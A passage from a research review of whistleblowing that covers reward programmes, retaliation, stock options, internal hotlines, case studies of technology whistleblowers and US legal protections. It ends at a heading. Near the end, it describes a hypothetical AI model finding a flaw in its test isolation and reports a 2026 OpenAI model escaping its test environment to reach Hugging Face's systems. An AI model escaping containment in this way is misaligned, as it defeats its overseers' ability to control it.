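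Longer investigations are weak evidence of better claims, because complicated claims and overworked officials would also lengthen investigations. The rise in settlements is more convincing, because the share of claims that settled should have fallen if larger rewards had mainly attracted bad ones.

A reward programme can be worthwhile even if few claims succeed. Investigating is worthwhile if the share of claims that succeed is greater than the cost of an investigation divided by the value of a success. That threshold was two-thirds in the earlier example of protected employees, but it is much lower for *qui tam* claims because a successful one is worth far more than the investigation costs. If an investigation cost $500,000, an invented figure, and a settlement brought in $3.8 million, one of the averages that Dey and colleagues report, the authorities would break even with a success rate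 of 13 per cent. This calculation leaves out the costs to innocent companies.

Dyck and colleagues also defended rewards on the grounds that healthcare had a lower share of frivolous lawsuits than other industries. But they counted lawsuits by shareholders, not claims by whistleblowers, so their comparison is weak evidence about whether rewards attract bad claims.

Rewards may also cause delay. If the reward is a percentage of the money recovered, a person can earn more by letting a fraud grow for another year before reporting it. Scheetz and Wall tested this using the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US law that expanded rewards for reporting financial misconduct. Office workers and managers read about frauds above and below the law's minimum size for a reward. Knowing about the law appeared to make participants more inclined to wait. In later interviews, people were confused about whether the minimum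 applied to the fraud or to the resulting penalty, even with the legal text in front of them.

These were stated intentions, which may overstate how coolly people would calculate at work. Waiting is also risky under the False Claims Act, which bars a lawsuit that repeats one somebody else has already filed. An employee who thinks colleagues know about the same fraud therefore has a reason to hurry. The rule also weakens the bystander problem, because an employee who leaves the report to a colleague gives up the reward.

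### The SEC's programme

Since August 2011, the SEC has run a reward programme under the Dodd-Frank Act that pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected. Before that, the SEC could reward only people who reported insider trading (Posner, 2016). According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Corporate Whistleblower Laws Deter Accounting Fraud?*, the SEC received more than 4,200 tips in the 2016 financial year and had by then awarded over $111 million to 34 people.

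That is an average of about $3.3 million each, but one award of more than $30 million accounted for over a quarter of the total. The figures cover only the programme's first five years. They also don't give a success rate, because cases take years to finish, several people may report the same fraud, and a useful tip earns nothing if the penalty is too small.

Tips also depend on whether employees know about the programme and trust the regulator. Heese and Leonelli write in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (2025) that employees are often unaware of such programmes, doubt that the regulator will investigate and fear retaliation.

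Whistleblowers seem to be involved in the more serious cases. In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, Call, Martin and colleagues (2018) compared enforcement cases with and without a whistleblower. When a whistleblower was involved, companies paid higher penalties and executives received longer prison sentences. This may be because whistleblowers supplied better evidence, or because employees are more likely to report the worst frauds. The researchers left out tips that led to no enforcement, so they could not measure how much time the authorities spent on useless ones.

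### Whether rewards deter fraud

The main benefit of a reward programme might be deterring managers from committing fraud. Berger and Lee suggest that managers who fear a report to the SEC will tighten their internal controls so they can find and correct a fraud before an employee reports it.

Researchers cannot test this idea by counting detected frauds, because a reward may change both the amount of fraud and the chance of detecting it. Suppose fraud falls from 100 cases to 80 after the government introduces a reward, while the share detected rises from 30 to 45 per cent. The number of detected frauds then rises from 30 to 36, even though total fraud fell.

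Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, therefore used the F-score, which uses a company's accounts to estimate how likely it is to be misreporting. They also needed a comparison group, because the Dodd-Frank programme applied to all listed American companies at almost the same time. They chose companies whose employees could already earn a reward under state law, since some states pay people who expose fraud at companies in which the state pension fund has invested. If rewards deter fraud, the federal programme should have reduced it less at these companies than at others.

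The results fitted this prediction. According to Chicago Booth, companies not previously covered by state reward laws lowered their F-scores more than the others did, by up to 22 per cent. In a related dissertation, Lee used differences in when states adopted these laws, between 1987 and 2010, to estimate that being covered by one reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7 per cent.

The comparison has two weak points. State pension funds do not choose their investments at random, so the two groups of companies may have responded differently to the rest of the Dodd-Frank Act or to the recovery from the 2008 financial crisis. An F-score also measures the risk of fraud rather than fraud itself, and a company can improve its score by making its accounts look more ordinary. Still, in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, a short survey of research on rewards, Spagnolo and Nyreröd describe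 the evidence, including the evidence on deterrence, as "rather encouraging".

### What whistleblowers lose

Dyck and colleagues had only 17 named employees from whom to judge the consequences of reporting, while Dey and colleagues had data on 897 who had reported internally before filing a *qui tam* lawsuit. Of these, 37 per cent said their employer had fired them, 16 per cent described harassment, 10 per cent threats and 6 per cent demotion. About 20 per cent described no retaliation. Because they were all suing their employer, they were probably treated worse than the average internal reporter and had a reason to emphasise the retaliation.

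The researchers then used a professional networking site to trace the later careers of 89 of the whistleblowers. The average gap before the next job was 1.1 years. The next job was as good as the old one or better for 52 per cent of them and worse for 10 per cent, and another 21 per cent became self-employed. People whose careers have collapsed may be less likely to keep an online profile, so these figures may be too favourable.

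To estimate lost income, Dey and colleagues matched 86 of these people with coworkers of similar age and position at the same company. They had no salary data, so they used the median income of each person's neighbourhood. By this measure, whistleblowers' income was 7.3 to 8.6 per cent lower, or about $5,500 to $6,500 a year, and the gap remained ten years after the lawsuit. Rates of divorce and bankruptcy did not clearly differ. The income measure detects a loss only if the whistleblower moves house, so somebody who lost half their salary but stayed in the same home would appear to have lost nothing.

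Dey and colleagues argue that rewards make up for these losses. They estimate the expected reward as

18.5% chance of a settlement × $3.8 million × 20% share = about $140,000

which would cover a loss of $6,500 a year for more than 21 years. This average is misleading for an individual. Most of the lawsuits did not settle, so most whistleblowers bore the loss and received nothing, while a few received a great deal. The estimate also ignores lawyers' fees and a wait that averaged four years. Daniel, from the earlier example, could not pay his rent with a small chance of a large award.

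### Softening the loss of a job

If the loss of income keeps people silent, a smaller loss should produce more reports. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020; published in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics* in 2021) tested this using large increases in unemployment benefits. American states set their own benefits, so employees who do the same job in different states can lose different amounts of income if their employer fires them. The researchers examined whether employees at individual workplaces made more safety complaints to the regulator after benefits rose.

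Complaints rose when benefits were higher. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the additional complaints had merit. The increase was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations and weak internal controls. In the inequality set out earlier, higher benefits reduce L, the loss from retaliation, without changing the chance that a report works.

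The study's weak point is that states do not raise benefits at random. A state government that becomes more sympathetic to workers might both raise benefits and encourage safety inspections, and either could increase complaints. But such a change should affect well-run and badly run companies alike, so it would not easily explain why the increase was concentrated where employees had most to fear. Higher benefits might also have increased complaints by making workplaces more dangerous, for example if employees took less care. An earlier summary of the study, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, says the researchers ruled out an increase in misconduct itself.

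According to the same summary, a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by an estimated 36.9 per cent. This figure is much less certain than the direction of the effect. Higher benefits replace only part of a salary, so the estimate extrapolates from reducing the loss to removing it entirely. People may not respond in proportion to the reduction. For example, Daniel would report only if his loss fell from 200 units to below 100, so a reduction to 150 would not change his decision.

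Silent observers in the federal surveys mentioned futility more often than fear, but the study suggests that the consequences of retaliation still matter, because complaints rose when only the cost of losing a job had changed. Safety complaints are also closer to warnings about a dangerous product than reports of accounting fraud are, although an inspector can usually confirm a workplace hazard, such as a machine without a guard, by visiting.

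The effect of legal protection against dismissal is less clear. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave this protection to employees of listed companies who report accounting fraud. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, employees exposed 18 per cent of frauds before the Act and 13 per cent after it. The researchers found no evidence that the protection had encouraged employees to report fraud. They suggested that it does little to prevent ostracism or a blocked promotion, and does not help if the company goes bankrupt.

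However, part of the fall in the employees' share occurred because auditors exposed 24 per cent of the frauds after the Act, up from 6 per cent before it. That lowers everyone else's share even if they report as often as before. With the auditors' cases removed, the employees' share fell only from about 19 to 17 per cent. Several other reforms took effect at nearly the same time, so the effect of the protection can't be isolated from these figures.

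### Shares and silence

A company can also make silence more valuable by granting stock options. An option gives an employee the right to buy the company's shares at a fixed price, so it gains value as the share price rises. Suppose an employee has options to buy 10,000 shares at $20 each when the market price is $30. Her options are worth $100,000 if she uses them now. If she exposes a fraud and the share price falls by 20 per cent, the average fall that Dyck and colleagues found, the shares trade at $24 and she loses $60,000 of that value, even if nobody retaliates against her.

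The earlier inequality needs one more term to include this. An observer reports if

p × (B − E) + M > q × L

where E is the value of the shares that she loses if the report works. In the earlier example, Ruth reported because her expected benefit of 40 was greater than her expected loss of 24. If a successful report would also cost her 60 units in shares, her expected benefit falls to 0.3 × 40 + 10, or 22, and she stays silent. A ban on retaliation would not restore this loss, and neither would anonymity.

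Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, looked for this pattern in 784 shareholder lawsuits against 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. They compared the options that these companies gave ordinary employees with those given by similar companies that had not faced such accusations, and with the same companies' grants before and after the misreporting. Posner gives the main figures:

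| Companies and period | Options granted, as a share of all the company's shares |
|---|---|
| Misreporting companies, before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Misreporting companies, during the misreporting | 2.49% |
| Misreporting companies, after its discovery | 1.67% |
| Comparison companies | 1.62% |
| Misreporting companies with an employee whistleblower | 1.37% |
| Misreporting companies without one | 2.44% |

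The last two rows cover the period of misreporting. During that period, companies without a whistleblower granted 78 per cent more options than companies with one. Their employees also held more options in total, equal to 6.14 per cent of the company's shares, compared with 3.47 per cent at companies with a whistleblower. Call and colleagues concluded that companies can offer employees money to keep quiet, just as regulators can offer them money to report misconduct.

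The evidence that managers did this deliberately is weaker. Options at the misreporting companies rose only modestly when the misreporting began, from 2.17 to 2.49 per cent, and these companies already granted more options than the comparison companies. They may have been fast-growing businesses that favoured options and were under pressure to report good results. The fall after discovery could also have happened without any intention to buy silence, since a company in a scandal may have less to offer and employees may no longer want its shares.

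Other differences could also explain the whistleblowing figures. Employees who believe in their company may accept more of their pay in stock options and be slower to suspect fraud. Where morale is low, employees may hold fewer options and more of them may be willing to report. Call and colleagues described their evidence as "circumstantial" because they could not observe why anyone had stayed silent. In a published reply, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, another researcher agreed, found the evidence puzzling in several respects, and called for work that could rule out other explanations.

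Owning shares might encourage reporting rather than discourage it. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out the argument that executives who hold shares should want to stop a fraud before it grows large enough to destroy the company. This makes most sense for people who will hold their shares for years, since an employee who can sell next month gains more if the fraud stays hidden until then. Holderness et al. (2019), in *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management*, also caution that findings about executives' shares may not apply to ordinary employees.

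Even so, the incentive is worth taking seriously wherever employees hold much of their wealth in their employer's shares. It exists even without fraud, because an employee who thinks a lawful product is dangerous would also lose money if a successful warning delayed its sale. It also exists without a threat, such as a contract that lets the company cancel a former employee's shares.

### What internal reports reveal

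An employee whose company fixes the problem has little reason to sue, so court records mainly cover cases in which internal reporting failed. Among employees in Dey and colleagues' sample of these records who had reported internally first, 60 per cent said that the company had ignored the problem, 10 per cent that it had tried to cover it up, and only 6 per cent that it had opened an investigation.

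Employees in these records had most often reported to their direct supervisor (38 per cent) or to top management (34 per cent). Only 2 to 4 per cent had used a hotline, which lets employees report by telephone or online. Dey and colleagues suggest that this is because many private companies have no hotline, some hotlines do not work, or companies resolve most hotline complaints before they reach a court.

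Hotline records are better evidence on the last possibility. Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed reports from American companies' internal systems and found that companies with more reports tended to face fewer lawsuits and lower government fines. Many managers would expect the reverse, because they see a large number of complaints as a sign of trouble.

The number of reports depends on how many problems a company has and on how many of them employees report:

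reports = number of problems × share that employees report

In this invented example, one company has 50 problems and its employees report 60 per cent of them, or 30. Another has 80 problems, but its employees report only 10 per cent, or eight, because they expect nothing to happen if they report. The first company has more reports but fewer problems, and it can correct the 30 it knows about before a regulator or a court becomes involved. Managers at the second company have not heard about 72 of its problems.

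A high number of reports can also mean that a company has many problems. A third company with 150 problems and the same 60 per cent reporting rate would receive 90 reports. We can't tell it from a healthy company by the count alone, so it is useful to compare reports with later lawsuits and fines. This comparison is weaker than it could be because companies don't get trusted hotlines at random. Good managers may both encourage reports and prevent the misconduct that leads to lawsuits. If so, adding a hotline to a badly managed company might change very little.

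A company may also receive few reports because employees have trouble submitting them. Dey and colleagues cite a study of 250 companies by Soltes (2020), which found that 20 per cent had obstacles, such as incomplete telephone numbers and broken websites, that hindered reporting and at some companies made it impossible.

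## Case studies and interviews from technology firms

Court and company records show what a whistleblower alleged and what happened to the claim, but rarely what the person tried first or why colleagues with the same information said nothing. To find that out, researchers have to reconstruct individual cases or interview people. This takes hours per person, so the samples are small and the findings depend heavily on how researchers choose whom to study.

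### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026) wrote *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* to help governments design an office that would receive and investigate reports of AI companies breaking the law. They drew the 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and the other kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy.

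Each case took 90 to 180 minutes of research, mainly in interviews and newspaper articles. Beri and Baker recorded 58 features of each, covering the whistleblower, their actions and motives, the organisation and the wrongdoing. They gave a range when the answer was unclear from the sources. For example, at least 17 of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation and three other cases were unclear, so the share is between 57 and 67 per cent.

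| Feature | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Had a moral motive, alone or with others | at least 87% |
| Had a grudge | at least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Made the first report internally | 50% |
| Made the last report externally | at least 83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unfairly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Suffered damage to their career | 43–57% |

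Whistleblowers have an obvious reason to describe their motives as moral. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case and asking what colleagues in the same position stood to gain or lose. Their result is still a judgement based largely on press coverage, and journalists may favour whistleblowers they admire.

The cases also bear on whether futility or fear does more to keep people silent. Fear of retaliation was present in 13 of the 18 cases where the sources allowed a judgement, and doubts that anyone would act were present in 12 of 17. The two obstacles were about equally common, but all of these people reported anyway. Reporting despite such doubts counts against the strict version of Near and Miceli's suggestion that nobody reports without believing it will work, although a person can doubt that a report will succeed and still think it has a chance.

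### How choosing known cases biases the results

A list of notable whistleblowers leaves out people who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet, and most people whose reports achieved nothing. Without these people for comparison, a feature common among whistleblowers can't be treated as a cause of whistleblowing. At least 87 per cent of the sample had a moral motive, but if the same share of their silent colleagues were equally troubled, moral concern would not explain who spoke up. Beri and Baker collected information about colleagues who stayed silent, but it was too sparse and imprecise to publish.

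Famous cases also overstate how often whistleblowers suffer retaliation. Suppose 1,000 employees report wrongdoing and 370 of them suffer retaliation, the highest rate in the federal surveys. If 3 per cent of those 370 become well known, compared with 1 per cent of the other 630, there will be about 11 famous cases with retaliation and six without. Retaliation then appears in nearly two-thirds of the famous cases, as it does in Beri and Baker's sample, although only 37 per cent of the people who reported suffered it. A threefold difference is easy to believe, since a dismissal is more newsworthy than a report that a manager welcomed.

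The same applies to the reporting channel. Half of the sample first reported outside their organisation, which federal employees rarely did. A problem that a supervisor quietly fixes does not appear on a public list. Most people who successfully hide their identity do not appear on one either, and Beri and Baker accept this as one likely reason why only four of the 30 sought anonymity. Two of those four, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, both of whom leaked classified US documents, were later identified.

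Beri and Baker defend their sample by noting that some of its patterns match other research, such as a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers that found integrity, justice and altruism were the main motives. But the people in that study had all filed *qui tam* lawsuits. Because neither sample includes people who observed wrongdoing and stayed silent, both could have the same bias even where their findings agree.

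Case studies are more useful than surveys for establishing the order of events, because case histories usually include dates. In this sample, at least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it, and they tended to turn to more independent recipients over time.

### What an AI whistleblower office might do

Beri and Baker make ten recommendations. The office should pay whistleblowers a share of any penalty, perhaps a larger one than the SEC pays, and penalties should be large enough to cancel out the gains from breaking the law. Employers should be banned from retaliating, and whistleblowers who receive violent threats should get witness protection. People should be able to report anonymously, through a lawyer or online, and the office's computer security should be good enough to keep their names secret.

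The office would also need enough staff. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year, and Beri and Baker cite an estimate that only 30 to 50 employees sort them, or about 500 to 830 tips per employee. They also recommend publicising the programme, requiring training about it, having officials and industry leaders endorse it, and advising employees who are unsure whether they have grounds for a report.

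Several of these recommendations depend more on other research than on the 30 cases. Only four of the whistleblowers used a legal procedure that could have paid them, which is too few to show how well rewards work. Beri and Baker rely instead on economic theory and laboratory experiments. They also support anonymity mostly by reasoning about incentives.

The advice service follows more directly from the problems observers face. An AI engineer may not know whether an unreleased system counts as high-risk under the rules, and an adviser could help with that first decision. Rewards would do nothing for an employee whose employer has broken no law, because they are paid as a share of the penalty and there would be no penalty.

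### Bad news about software projects

Researchers can find silent observers more easily by asking about something more ordinary than a crime, such as a failing software project. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser used the term "mum effect" for people's reluctance to pass on unpleasant news. *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects* (Park, 2007) gives the example of CONFIRM, a travel reservation system that failed after several project team members did not tell senior management about technical problems they knew of.

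Under the 1985 definition, reporting a failing project is whistleblowing only if the employee thinks the practice is illegal, immoral or illegitimate. That makes the research useful here, because it covers employees who have to tell the powerful supporters of a lawful project, often without proof, that it is going wrong.

*Blowing the Whistle: How IS Auditors Can Turnaround Troubled Software Projects* (Keil, 1998) is based on telephone interviews with 42 information systems auditors, drawn from 75 who had taken part in an earlier survey and agreed to a follow-up. Each described one project, and about 30 discussed whistleblowing. Keil stopped when further interviews produced nothing new, so the study describes the range of reasons auditors gave but can't show how common each one was.

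Auditors in the earlier survey mostly agreed that detecting and reporting out-of-control projects was part of their job, with an average of 4.13 on a five-point scale. But many told Keil they were unwilling to do it. One thought that telling an executive to cancel a favourite project would be career suicide. Another had lost a job after an earlier report and, with a house and a family to support, would not risk it again. In the research described earlier, employees who regarded reporting as their duty reported more often, but the interviews suggest that a sense of duty may not be enough when auditors depend on the people running the project.

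Auditors who did speak up often found that senior managers would not act on bad news, which Keil calls the "deaf effect". After one auditor wrote many reports, the managers took the auditor out to lunch, expressed their appreciation and said they no longer needed the auditor's services. At another company, an audit manager warned that a new system could crash the core business, and the board cancelled the system. That manager had the trust of executives and a supportive audit director. One auditor said banks listened more because they had large audit departments, whereas the small department at another company had been "like a joke".

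Keil and his colleagues then turned to experiments. Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001), in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, tested people's reluctance to report bad news inside and outside the organisation, varying how much harm a failed project would cause. Park, whose dissertation Keil supervised, ran three more experiments in which participants read about a troubled project and said what they would do. He divided the decision into three steps: whether somebody ought to report the problem, whether the participant was personally responsible for reporting it, and whether they were willing to.

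The first experiment varied the type and scale of the harm and measured participants' morality and general willingness to communicate. Seven of Park's nine predictions held. Park, Keil and Kim later published this work in *The effect of IT failure impact and personal morality*. The second experiment examined time pressure and who was to blame for the problem, which matters when a company hires an outside supplier. All six predictions held, including that people who saw the matter as more urgent would be more willing to report it. Park, Im and Keil present this experiment in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*.

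The third experiment used eight versions of a scenario to vary the organisation's rules, its managers' behaviour and how much employees differed from top managers in characteristics such as age or sex. All three affected the "climate of silence", the shared belief that speaking up is pointless or dangerous, which made people less willing to report. The journal version, *Organizational silence and whistle-blowing on IT projects* (2009), reports that the three factors also affected willingness directly. The experiment supports Morrison and Milliken's idea that silence can be a feature of the workplace.

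Some links in this chain may be weak. In *The Trouble with Troubled Projects*, Petter, Randolph and colleagues (2016) found that people who saw a project as riskier were not necessarily more likely to think that somebody ought to report its problems. Perceived wrongdoing also did not significantly affect whether people felt responsible for reporting. Petter and colleagues suggest that company scandals and the laws that followed may have changed attitudes, and that internal and external reports may work differently. If seeing a greater risk does not reliably convince people that a report is needed, companies can't assume that employees who understand a danger will report it. All of these experiments measured intentions to report, which people overstate.

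### Ethical concerns of software engineers

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on, and what they had done about them. They ran the survey between May and August 2022, recruiting through Twitter, programming forums and a developer meetup, and received 115 responses, mostly from North America and Europe. They then interviewed 21 of the respondents for about 40 minutes each.

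The most common concerns were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Because people with concerns chose to take part, these numbers do not show how common each concern is among engineers. Widder and colleagues distinguish concerns more by how much of the company's business they call into question than by topic.

| What the concern was about | Example | What happened |
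|---|---|---|
| A bug | An error in software that simulated the safety of cranes | The company investigated and traced it to a data entry mistake |
| A feature | Rounding map coordinates in a way that would deny some homes flood insurance | The client rejected the engineer's alternative, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned |
| A whole product | Telecoms equipment that the engineer suspected a government was using for surveillance | He felt powerless because the product was already in use |
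| The company's purpose | Payday lending | The engineer thought it pointless to raise, since it meant asking the founders to close the business |

In several of these cases the engineers had good technical evidence, but the company's willingness to act depended on what it would cost. This fits the 1985 model, in which an organisation is less likely to stop a practice if it has no substitute for it. It also gives a concrete reason for the sense of futility many observers describe. An employee who thinks an AI company should not build its main product is in the same position as the engineer at the payday lender, even if the possible harm is far greater.

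Engineers tried many responses short of whistleblowing. Some presented ethical objections as business ones. A researcher who feared that facial identification would lead to surveillance persuaded his managers to choose an easier project by saying that the team was understaffed. Others asked to change projects, deliberately did poor work, resigned or turned down job offers. One man working on hospital software told his manager to discipline or fire him because he would not put patients at risk with an update, and the managers reconsidered it.

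Hardly anyone went outside the company. One engineer collected documents to take to the FBI but did not go through with it. In Hirschman's terms, most of those who failed to change the project chose exit over external voice. Exit often had little effect because the company could hire a replacement, but one contractor heard that a client had cancelled a project after he left.

Money and immigration status affected what engineers felt able to do. One interviewee explained that Indian engineers on American H-1B work visas often have to find another job quickly or leave the country. Daniel, in the earlier example, is in this position. Others found it easier to act because they had savings, no dependants or parents who would help. Some respondents found it harder to object to a boss they liked, and one said that remote work had helped because he cared less about his manager's opinion.

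In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of software practitioners, 61 per cent of 123 people who had noticed ethical issues in their software felt that others valued their opinions on these issues. About 25 per cent said they could rarely or never intervene, and 19 per cent rarely or never shared their views with more senior colleagues. Women shared their views with senior colleagues significantly more often than men did, the reverse of the pattern among federal employees in 1983. The high rate of speaking up does not mean that software engineers are unusually willing to blow the whistle, because telling a senior colleague that a design seems unfair is much easier than accusing someone of fraud.

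More recent interviews with AI engineers produced similar findings. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes research by Alessia Vlasceanu with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers could readily identify problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, and many described safeguards they wanted but could not introduce. Vlasceanu calls this "ethical awareness without ethical agency". The engineers blamed deadlines, commercial pressure, box-ticking procedures and rewards for working fast.

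The university did not say how many engineers took part when it announced these findings, and the researchers plan a larger survey to test them. People who say they knew of a problem but could not act may also underestimate what they could have done, because that is easier than admitting they did not try. However, some of the engineers Widder and colleagues interviewed had proposed a fix and been refused, so at least some of the obstacles were real.

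### Six named technology whistleblowers

In 2026, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which helps insiders at AI companies find legal and other support, published histories of six named people from AI and large technology companies. Their disclosures and their lives afterwards varied widely.

| Person and company | Concern | What became of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement on leaving, risking about $2 million in shares | Founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
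| Frances Haugen, Facebook | Harms described in the company's internal research | Founded a non-profit and campaigned for regulation |
| Jack Poulson, Google | A censored search engine for China | Resigned and founded Tech Inquiry, a research group |
| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Safety, after an incident that he helped to prevent | Won two legal cases and about £10,000, but remains unemployed |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft | An image generator that produced violent and sexual pictures | Still works for the company |
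| Timnit Gebru, Google | Executives' decision to block research on the risks of AI | Lost her job and founded a research institute |

According to AIWI, all six raised their concerns internally before going outside. Poulson, for example, spent about a month asking for an explanation inside Google before he resigned. This fits the 1985 model, in which the process can repeat with a new recipient. It also suggests that a company usually has a chance to respond before the public hears about a problem.

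AIWI also reports that every case led to some change at the company, but this does not show how often raising a concern succeeds. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, 16 of which are anonymous disclosures to journalists. Someone who raised a concern and achieved nothing is less likely to have left the public records that these histories depend on. "Change" also covers very different results, from Google abandoning its Chinese search engine to Microsoft updating safety features on a product it never withdrew.

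AIWI invited the whistleblowers to comment on their histories but did not contact the companies. This matters most where the two sides disagree about basic facts. For example, AIWI says Gebru was dismissed, whereas Google said at the time that it had accepted her resignation. The whistleblowers' losses are easier to establish than the causes. Even Krupski, who won in court, received far less than a lost career is worth. Four of the others were in fields where they could start their own organisations.

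### Frances Haugen at Facebook

Haugen's case is a useful test of the predictors because much of it is public. She joined Facebook in 2019 as a product manager and worked on a team that dealt with election misinformation and related harms. Before leaving in 2021, she copied thousands of pages of internal research and discussions. The *Wall Street Journal* began publishing articles based on them in September 2021. The following month, she revealed her identity on television and testified before a US Senate subcommittee.

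Haugen's evidence was unusually strong because Facebook's own staff had written it. According to one slide, Instagram, which Facebook owns, made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. This fits the 1985 model, in which strong evidence makes reporting more likely. But the strength of the evidence can't explain why Haugen in particular spoke up, because many employees could read much of the same material on an internal network, and almost none of them disclosed it outside the company.

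Her low dependence on the company may be a better explanation. She had already left when her name became public, so Facebook could no longer fire her, and she later told the *New York Times* that she could support herself because she had bought cryptocurrency at the right time. In the earlier inequality, her L was small. This is only one case, though, and other former employees with savings stayed silent.

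She gave documents to journalists and, with help from lawyers at the non-profit Whistleblower Aid, filed complaints with the SEC. The complaints alleged that Facebook had misled investors by making public statements that its own research contradicted. She therefore had to show only that the company had described a harmful product falsely, not that the product was illegal. Filing with the SEC also gave her a stronger claim to legal protection than going only to a newspaper would have.

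Facebook disputed Haugen's account. It said the one-in-three figure applied only to girls who already had body image problems, and that on 11 of the 12 issues in the research, more struggling girls said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. The company also pointed out that Haugen had worked there for less than two years, had managed nobody and had not worked on some of the subjects she discussed. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, rejected the claim that Facebook promoted anger for profit, arguing that advertisers do not want to appear beside angry content.

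Haugen's short service and junior position bear on whether she interpreted the documents correctly, though not on whether they were genuine. Internal research can be preliminary, and an outsider who sees only the most alarming slides may get the wrong impression. Both sides had the evidence and disagreed largely about what it meant, which is also likely when an AI researcher and an employer disagree about a safety test.

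Haugen's disclosure was widely publicized, but its effect is harder to judge. Facebook paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram after the first articles appeared. AIWI credits her testimony with directly shaping the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act. However, the European Commission had proposed the EU law in December 2020 and the British government had published a draft of the UK law in May 2021, months before the articles. Haugen gave evidence to legislators in both places while they were revising the texts, so she may have strengthened the laws.

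## What the law protects when an AI danger breaks no law

Frances Haugen could present Facebook's research as evidence that the company had misled investors, so her complaint concerned a possible breach of the law. An employee who thinks a product is dangerous may have no breach to report. Most American employers can dismiss people for any reason the law does not forbid, so that employee's job is safe only if a statute makes the warning a protected disclosure, a report for which the law forbids retaliation.

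The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has instead passed laws for particular industries and offences, often after a scandal, and most of them protect reports that an employer broke the law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that AI safety warnings generally fall outside these laws. Some other industries have laws that also protect reports of danger. Railway workers, for example, have federal protection if they report a hazardous condition in good faith, whether or not anyone has broken a rule.

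When an AI danger breaks no law, an employee's legal protection for reporting it depends heavily on where they work. Suppose Helen is an engineer at a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. She tests a new model in an environment that is supposed to be cut off from the internet. She learns from the logs that the model has found a flaw in the barrier, and she believes it could escape. Her manager thinks the risk is small and continues the tests. No federal statute sets how secure a test environment must be.

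In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues use this case to argue that an employee who had seen the danger beforehand and told the government might have had no legal protection.

### Fraud laws and the effect of a stock-market listing

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders, a breach of an SEC rule, or mail, wire or bank fraud. It covers companies that have listed their shares in the United States or must file regular reports with the SEC, as well as their subsidiaries and contractors. Employees can report to a federal agency, Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate.

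An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. If the department hasn't decided within 180 days, she can sue in federal court. An employee who wins gets her job back, her lost pay with interest and her legal costs. She has to show that her report contributed to the decision to punish her, but the Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) that she doesn't have to prove the employer meant to retaliate. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report.

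Helen's worry about the test environment is not a report of fraud, but it could be one if the company had told investors that it tests its models in secure isolation while its managers knew about the flaw. If the company had instead warned investors that its models might escape, Helen would have no fraud to report, although the danger would be the same.

A stock-market listing therefore helps an AI company's employees by bringing them under Sarbanes-Oxley. It also helps them by requiring the company to publish a prospectus, regular financial reports and a list of the risks it faces, any of which an employee might know to be misleading. OpenAI and Anthropic both developed as private companies, so their employees' protection depends largely on whether and when each company lists. Google DeepMind already belongs to a listed company, Alphabet, but its headquarters are in London, and American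 courts have generally refused to apply the Act's ban on retaliation to people who work abroad.

Companies listed on a stock exchange must let employees complain confidentially to the board's audit committee about accounting and auditing, but listing does not create a protected channel for safety concerns.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 can also protect employees of unlisted companies, because a company that raises money privately can still defraud its investors. Its remedies are stronger and include double back pay and the right to go directly to federal court. However, the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the Act's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC. If Helen told her manager that the company was misleading investors and he fired her before she reported it to the SEC, Dodd-Frank would not protect her.

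SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to hinder a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up any whistleblower award. Helen's employer could not use a confidentiality agreement to stop her from giving the SEC evidence of a misleading statement. But the rule gives her no right to sue, and it does not cover reports to journalists or to a government body that evaluates AI models.

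### What counts as a "substantial and specific danger"

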